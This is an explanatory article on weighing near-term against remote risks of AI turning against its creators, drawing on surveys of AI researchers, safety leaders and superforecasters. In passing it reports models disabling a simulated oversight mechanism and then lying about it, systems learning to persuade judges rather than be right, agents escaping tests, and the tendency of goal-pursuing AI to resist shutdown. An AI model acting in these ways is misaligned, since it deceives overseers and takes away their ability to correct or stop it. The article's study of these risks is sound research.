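# How much weight to give to remote and to near-term concerns about AI turning against its creators

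## What does it mean for AI to turn against its creators, and which concerns are near-term?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as writing text and computer code, recognising faces or planning a route. The leading systems are general-purpose, so the same system can draft letters, write programs and operate a computer for its user. Engineers train such a system by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs score well on the training examples, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They cannot fully predict what it will do in a situation that the examples did not contain.

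Two concerns about AI compete for funding and lawmakers' attention. Some people fear that future AI systems will escape human control and disempower or kill humanity. Others think the harms AI does now or may do within a few years, such as fraud and unfair decisions about jobs and loans, deserve attention first. The dispute is partly about probabilities and partly about values, but much of it arises because people on both sides use "near-term" and "AI risk" to mean several different things.

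### What "turning against its creators" covers

An AI system turns against its creators when it pursues an aim they did not intend, resists correction, or takes power away from people. A system has an aim in this sense if its outputs keep steering events toward some result, whatever goes on inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, likewise defines the relevant abilities by observable outputs and assumes nothing about consciousness or feelings. A system can therefore turn against its creators without malice, just as a chess program can beat a player without hating them.

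An AI system that is good at pursuing a goal its makers did not want will often resist shutdown and gather resources. It cannot achieve the goal if people switch it off, and money, computing power and access help with almost any goal.

*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, developers may specify the goal badly. In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human judges that they were right without becoming right more often. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

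Danger also requires ability and opportunity, which the coin agent lacks. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say it requires a system that has the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the chance. Working from evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities, although some models in laboratory tests, told to reach a goal "at all costs", had disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. They also recognise a passive form of loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any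 system resisting them.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Loss of control over AI can fall short of this if people regain control, even after great harm. An existential catastrophe can also happen without loss of control, if an AI system follows someone's instructions to make a sufficiently destructive weapon.

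That last case is *misuse*, which is harm that people do with AI rather than harm an AI system does on its own account. When a gang has a chatbot write scam messages, the system does what its user wants. Ordinary accidents, such as when a system invents a fact or writes faulty code that brings down a website, do not involve an unwanted aim either. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would happen if someone blocked the harmful route. A system with a plain fault stops, or fails again in the same place. A system with an unwanted aim tends to reach the same result by another route. In a case of misuse, the person looks for another route.

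The test does not settle every case. Someone could instruct an AI system to evade human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control, and this misuse would then lead to loss of control. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, which is harm that no single actor intends, such as mass unemployment. They concede that many of the more than 1,600 risks in one catalogue do not fit cleanly into one category.

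### From Turing to the 2023 statement

The worry that AI could turn against its creators is older than the systems it concerns. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and at some stage to take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

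Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the fullest early account of how machines could cause harm without ill will. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that machines must always remain subject to people because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. He cited a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also warned that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not know that they should turn it off until it is too late, even with the switch in reach. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier,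 and a machine trained on war games that wins on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener concluded that people who start such a machine had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The bottle factory is a mild case of misalignment in the modern sense, because only the owner loses his money. A catastrophe for humanity would require a machine that people cannot outmanoeuvre, and Good's argument was meant to show how one could arise. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was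 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good left open how much harder each improvement is than the one before, which determines whether the process is fast or slow. He opened the paper by writing that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not calling for caution. Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote the passage usually omit that opening sentence.

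The idea stayed on the margins for decades. Baum (2016) credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with his book *Superintelligence*, and public figures such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk with bringing it to wide attention, and reports that many people in the AI community received it poorly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that named the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. The statement gives no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it honestly. The signatures are therefore evidence of concern, but little evidence of how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

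### What "near-term" and "remote" run together

The field had long been divided into two groups, which Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described one camp as focused on immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias (computer decisions that treat some group unfairly), and the other on less certain, longer-term concerns, such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They thought the divide was a mistake, because policies and collaborations set up now could shape what happens much later, and people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasting. The distinction persists in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which says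 that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, works on present and near-future ones, and objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives.

A more basic criticism is that the two labels do not mark the ends of any one scale. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions in use and found, for example, an author who defined near-term issues by date (those society is grappling with today) and long-term issues by technology (those that arise with much more advanced AI). They separated four dimensions:

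- capabilities: does the concern involve today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- impacts: do the effects on society come soon or far in the future?
- certainty: is the issue well understood or speculative?
- extremity: does the concern include harms of every size, or mainly very large ones?

All four are matters of degree, and confusing them has consequences. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read it, the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it is to work on the risk today, not about when superhuman AI would arrive.

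Weighing risks also requires separating two meanings of "certainty", how probable a harm is and how well anyone knows that probability. A fair twenty-sided die shows a 1 with probability 5%, and thousands of throws can confirm it. A researcher may also put 5% on permanent human disempowerment, but that estimate is much less firmly established because it rests only on arguments and early signs. With this distinction, four concerns that often come up compare as follows.

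| | When the harm comes | How probable it is | How severe it is | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring system | Now | It already happens | Serious for the applicants it turns away | Many documented cases |
| Agent that breaks out of a test | Now | It has happened | Limited so far | A few cases, with technical reports |
| AI-aided pandemic | Possibly within a few years | Disputed | Up to many millions of deaths, with recovery likely | Indirect |
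| Permanent human disempowerment | Disputed: years, decades or never | Disputed, from near zero to very high | Existential | Arguments, laboratory experiments, early signs |

The hiring system is the standard near-term concern in every column. Grey and Segerie count bias in hiring among the harms already on record, and cite a public database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. But the effects may also be long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present-day systems could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Escaped agents are also near in time, with several examples in 2026, but have done little damage by comparison. People care about them mostly as a possible sign of what more capable systems would do.

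The pandemic example is hard to classify. It is a case of misuse, so no AI system turns against anyone. It may be as near-term as the hiring system, but its severity is much closer to that of disempowerment. The evidence is also thin. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that it remains hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hold novices back.

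Here, a "near-term concern" is a concern about harm of any size that AI does now or may do within a few years. A "remote concern" is about harm that is far off in time, improbable, or both. For example, someone who expects vastly more capable AI within five years, but thinks it will probably remain under control, considers disempowerment improbable but not far off in time.

Disempowerment differs from other harms because nobody recovers from it. Grey and Segerie distinguish existential from catastrophic risk by whether recovery is possible. After a catastrophe, even one affecting a tenth of the world's population, the survivors can learn from the mistake and rebuild.

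### What it means to put a probability on a unique event

An insurer can use records of other houses to estimate that a house has a 0.3% chance of burning down this year, but we have no records of other civilizations that built advanced AI. A probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is therefore a *credence*, a degree of belief stated as a probability. A person's credence in this outcome is informally called "p(doom)".

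A credence still has a definite meaning. A person can measure their credence in an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 by comparing it with the chance of blindly drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. If the catastrophe seems more likely, they increase how many of the 100 balls are red, and if it seems less likely, they reduce it. When the two seem equally likely, the number of red balls is their credence in per cent. The question has to specify the event and the date. A person's credence in any severe loss of human power at any time, for example, can be higher than their credence in extinction by 2100, but not lower.

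Checking a credence is harder. If a forecaster has given 10% to each of hundreds of events, we can check whether about a tenth of them happened. A single event provides very little evidence of whether a credence was reasonable. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a credence of 5%, another gives it 20%, and 2100 arrives without one. The first person had put 95% on what happened and the second 80%, so the outcome favours the first by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and doesn't show that either was wrong.

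### Why the mean and the median differ

Researchers who survey people about such credences must choose how to summarize the answers, and the choice can greatly change the reported figure. Suppose five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 20%, which is four times the median.

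The mean is higher than the median because the answers are skewed. Nobody can answer below 0%, so someone less worried than the median respondent, who answered 5%, can lower the mean of the five answers by at most one point, while the person who answered 80% raises it by 15. If that person had answered 30% instead, the mean would fall from 20% to 10% and the median would stay at 5%. In surveys of AI researchers, the mean also tends to be well above the median.

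Which figure is better depends on its purpose. The median describes a typical respondent and is little affected by a careless or extreme answer, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried respondents are; the two highest answers could both be 99% without changing it. The mean takes full account of those answers. It is also the probability to use if each of the five respondents seems equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance of each answer averages out at 20%. The median is the better guide for someone who suspects that the 80% came from a misread question.

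## What probabilities do AI researchers give?

In the latest round of the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and the mean was 18.3%. The research project AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. That month, several AI researchers also made their own estimates public. These ranged from about 10% to 70%, but they were for different events over different periods.

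### Whom the surveys reached

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013 and published it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people and got 170 answers. They asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, which they described as an existential catastrophe, got 18% on average. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) and 8% among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors.

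Since 2016, Katja Grace has led four rounds of a survey of a more uniform group, researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the 2023 questions repeat those of 2016 and 2022, so the rounds can be read as a series.

| Round | Researchers invited | Invitations | Response rate | Respondents |
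|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 21% | 352 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | About 4,270 | 17% | 738 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues, including those two | Over 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 |

According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied to the survey in the last row in 2024, and AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies, which build the largest systems, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

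### What the questions ask

In one question, included in every round, respondents are asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide a probability of 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

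That option is vague, since a respondent could count a lasting global dictatorship as extremely bad. In 2022 AI Impacts therefore added direct questions. They all concern the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is what an existential catastrophe means here. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give three versions. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and then names a cause of that outcome:

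- the general wording: "future AI advances";
- the loss-of-control wording: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems";
- the 100-year wording: "future AI advances" again, but with the outcome falling "within the next 100 years".

Only the loss-of-control wording is about AI that people cannot control. A respondent who mainly fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus should count that fear under the general wording but not under the loss-of-control wording. Neither of these wordings sets a date, so someone who expects the catastrophe in 300 years should still count it.

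Surveys of "catastrophic" AI harm often set a far lower threshold than AI Impacts does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set it at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a question that requires only 50 deaths. Because the thresholds differ so much, the percentages from these surveys should not be listed alongside those from AI Impacts.

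### What the researchers answered

| Round | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "Extremely bad" impact | Up to 352 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" impact | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | General wording | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control wording | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| 2023 | General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
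| 2023 | Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | 100-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | General wording | – | 10% | 18.3% |
| 2024 | Three wordings pooled | 1,489 | – | 18.2% |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median respondent also gave a 20% probability to an extremely good impact and 25% to one that is good on balance. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

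Some of these estimates are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way future AI advances could cause an existential catastrophe, so the loss-of-control wording describes a narrower event than the general wording and should get a lower probability, but it got a higher one in both years. Each respondent saw only one of the direct questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the means differed by 3.2 points in 2023, and with 1,321 and 661 answers, a gap that large would seldom arise by chance. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

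The "extremely bad" question shows the same kind of problem. It covers more outcomes than extinction and disempowerment, and it assumes that the powerful machines get built, so its mean should be the highest in the table, but in 2023 it was the lowest, at 9%. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five options may leave less for the last one. Whatever the reason, a change of wording can shift the mean by more than it shifts from one year to the next, which limits what anyone can conclude from the trend.

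Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability on the general wording barely changed, while the mean for an "extremely bad" impact fell from 14% to 9%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, but researchers as a group did not become clearly more worried about extinction.

From 2023 to 2024, the median answer to the general wording doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only 2.1 points. A median can jump like this when many people answer in round numbers. Suppose 52 of 100 respondents answer 5% or less, several of them exactly 5%, and the other 48 answer 10% or more. If three people move from 5% to 10%, the median rises from 5% to 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.15 points. Something similar probably happened here, along with a modest real increase. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 across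 the three wordings together.

The spread of opinion matters more than either average. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. In 2023, 42% of those who answered the "extremely bad" question gave a probability below 5%. Grace and colleagues infer from this disagreement that there is no strong evidence, understood by all the experts, that such an outcome is certain or implausible.

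Optimists and pessimists overlap in their answers, so a researcher who gives a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome may well expect AI to turn out fine. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

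### How soon they expect very capable AI

The researchers have changed their minds much more about how soon very capable AI will arrive. AI Impacts combines their answers into a single forecast of the year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being feasible. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and still 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). It then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

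The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, the 2024 respondents answered 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet Grace and colleagues found a gap of about 70 years between the answers in 2023 and could not say what caused it. The fall in the expected wait is better evidence than any of the dates because it appears in the answers to both questions. For occupations, the date was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

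Researchers' views on the "intelligence explosion", the runaway improvement that I. J. Good described in the 1960s, hardly changed. In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty.

All of these answers were given before 2025, and some of the forecasts now look too slow. In 2023 respondents thought it would take 22 years for AI to prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals, and 27 years for it to solve long-standing open problems such as those with a Millennium Prize. In September 2026 the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Respondents who underestimated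 progress in mathematics may also have underestimated progress toward high-level machine intelligence. This doesn't show that the extinction estimates were too low, because faster progress would raise the estimate for this century only if our ability to control AI doesn't keep up.

### What worries them most

AI Impacts also lists scenarios for the next thirty years and asks how much concern each one deserves. These are the shares of respondents in 2024 who answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern, as Portfolio reports them:

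| Scenario | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |

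The first five are things people do with AI or effects of AI on society, and the last is misalignment. The order was much the same in 2023, when false information ranked first at 86%.

Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may find a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the answers can't separate these. The table therefore doesn't rank the scenarios by how bad they would be. Deepfakes already exist, so a respondent who thinks them moderately harmful has good reason to tick "substantial". Someone who gives a misaligned AI a 5% chance of ending human civilisation could reasonably tick either "extreme" or "a little".

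Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could write in any answer. That is compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can think there is a one-in-ten chance of something terrible and still think mostly about other problems.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also gave some researchers a summary of an argument for worrying about misalignment. The argument, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that an advanced AI system will deliver exactly what people ask for, which may differ from what they want. Of these researchers, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not, in general, think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. AI Impacts also asked whether at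 least some leading AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of those who answered, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance.

### Faster or slower?

Despite estimates like these, there was no majority for slowing down AI development in 2024. AI Impacts asked respondents what global speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future, and told them to assume that all projects would speed up or slow down equally. Of the respondents, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower.

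A year earlier, 38% had preferred faster progress and 35% slower. The total who wanted slower progress barely changed, but the share who wanted *much* slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. Support for more safety research was far broader. In 2024, 72% wanted society to prioritize it more or much more, compared with 70% in 2023.

Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. The earlier figure of 34% came from a question about the preferred speed of all AI progress, so the increase does not measure how many people changed their minds.

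### Why safety specialists give higher numbers

In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Compared with the AI Impacts figures, the median is two and a half times as high and the mean is nearly twice as high.

AI safety specialists may give higher probabilities because they have spent years on the arguments and experiments and know something that the average author of a machine-learning paper does not. Or people who already thought the risk was high may have gone into AI safety, while people who thought it negligible went to work on something else. Either explanation could also apply to Müller and Bostrom's respondents from the conferences on general AI, who gave three times the figure of the most-cited authors.

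The AI Impacts data do not settle which explanation is right. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk before the survey tended to give higher numbers, but either explanation would account for that. It would help to follow people who start out undecided and see how their estimates change as they learn more. Without such evidence, it seems equally wrong to treat the 25% as better informed than the 10% and to dismiss it as the opinion of a like-minded group. With 59 respondents, the result also depends on who is counted as a leader.

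### The individual estimates of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon didn't give a probability, but others then gave theirs.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* includes qualifications that were often left out. The figure was his personal view, not Anthropic's, it concerned future systems, and he later said that the risk from current models was low. He also wrote that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article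 changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years, according to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it". He was accepting a number that someone had put to him, so it would be misleading to record it as an independent estimate that agrees with Hubinger's.

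Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, gave a shorter time span. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People might survive such a loss of control, and "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%.

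The highest figures are harder to compare with the rest. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% for human extinction with no time limit. It also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. We can infer little about his overall estimate without knowing how likely he thinks that condition is. If Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

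Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed Irving for a video series with current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave a probability of at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high. SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, repeats Palisade's warning that it approached people through its contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented in the sample.

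Hubinger is much more worried than the median AI Impacts respondent, although his number and the survey's median are both 10%. His 10% covers ten years, whereas the median respondent in 2023 gave only 5% for the next hundred years, even counting disempowerment as well as extinction.

### The sceptics

Sceptics are less likely to publish a number, so a list of public estimates will make the field look more alarmed than it is. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, gave no number when he dismissed the extinction arguments in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). He called them "sci-fi" and said the leading companies find them tempting because they help with recruiting.

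That charge has some force against statements by company employees. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But it is a much weaker explanation for the survey results. Most of the 2023 respondents had nothing to gain from an anonymous answer about extinction, and the 2024 sample, if anything, included too few people from the leading companies.

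Other specialists share Guerrero-Saade's view that the public fear is overdone. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5% or 10%. Presumably many researchers think the public worries about the wrong things, or for the wrong reasons, but still see some cause for worry.

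Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, lack lasting memory, cannot really plan and do not understand the physical world, and that making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He thinks human-level intelligence will require a different design, and that engineers can build safeguards into it from the start.

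If LeCun is right about language models, estimates for the next decade, such as Hubinger's, should fall a lot. Estimates without a time limit should fall much less, because a different design might arrive in 2045 and people would then have to control that instead. How far those estimates should fall depends on his claim about built-in safeguards, which he can't test without a human-level system.

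CityNews also reports that many AI researchers hold a view between the two camps. They fear people, groups or states using AI to wipe out their adversaries more than they fear AI agents deciding to end humanity. On this view, much of the 10% would be the risk of misuse. The surveys only partly support this. Researchers were more concerned about engineered viruses than about a powerful AI with badly set goals, but they gave their highest probabilities when AI Impacts asked them directly about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control.

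## What do trained forecasters expect, and why do they differ from specialists?

*Superforecasters* are people who have proved accurate on short-run questions, mostly about world politics. Few AI researchers have a forecasting record that anyone has checked. In a 2022 tournament that included both groups, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

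### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, the participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts were AI specialists. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general.

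The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions about the next three years or less, ten years ahead, and thirty years or more ahead. Participants went through four stages, and in the later ones superforecasters and experts discussed their forecasts with each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

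Nobody in 2022 could score a forecast about 2100. But participants also predicted each other's long-run forecasts, and the organisers could check those predictions straight away.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the tournament's median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
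| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The two groups differ mainly on how likely an AI catastrophe is (the first row). The specialists' figure for extinction is a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth, so both groups seem to think that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for extinction from nuclear war and from biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. On short-run AI questions the two groups were often close. The specialists expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, for example, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. (Both were too slow on AI progress in general, the superforecasters more so, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported.)

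### Why four months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. Participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than weighing the evidence methodically and updating as probability theory prescribes. They may have felt freer to do this on more distant questions, because they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

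The first of these findings has another possible explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses people has no reason to make an unusual forecast for 2024 but good reason to make one for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain away, since misjudging what other participants think is a mistake whatever the truth about AI, but it concerns only one side. The superforecasters faced just as little penalty for a wrong answer about 2100, and if they were too ready to assume that the world changes slowly, nothing in the tournament would have corrected them.

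The disagreement may also have more mundane causes. Participants later recalled that the two groups began to exchange views only after months of work, when people were putting in less effort, and that they did so in written comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

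The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which human extinction from AI is a common worry. Still, their 3% is consistent with other researchers' answers. In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, the median machine-learning author gave 5% for a broader event, extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no time limit.

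### Bringing the two sides together

The institute tested Alexander's objection in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. It also recruited 11 researchers who worked on AI safety or otherwise knew AI well, and whom it expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study. The institute deliberately chose groups that disagreed widely in order to find out what their disagreement consisted of, so neither group's median represents a wider population.

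The sceptics first read the main arguments for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The two sides argued on a forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people (or a world economy below $1 trillion a year) for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it leaves out a future in which billions of people live on under the permanent control of AI. These are the estimates for such a catastrophe from AI by 2100:

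| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, before | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

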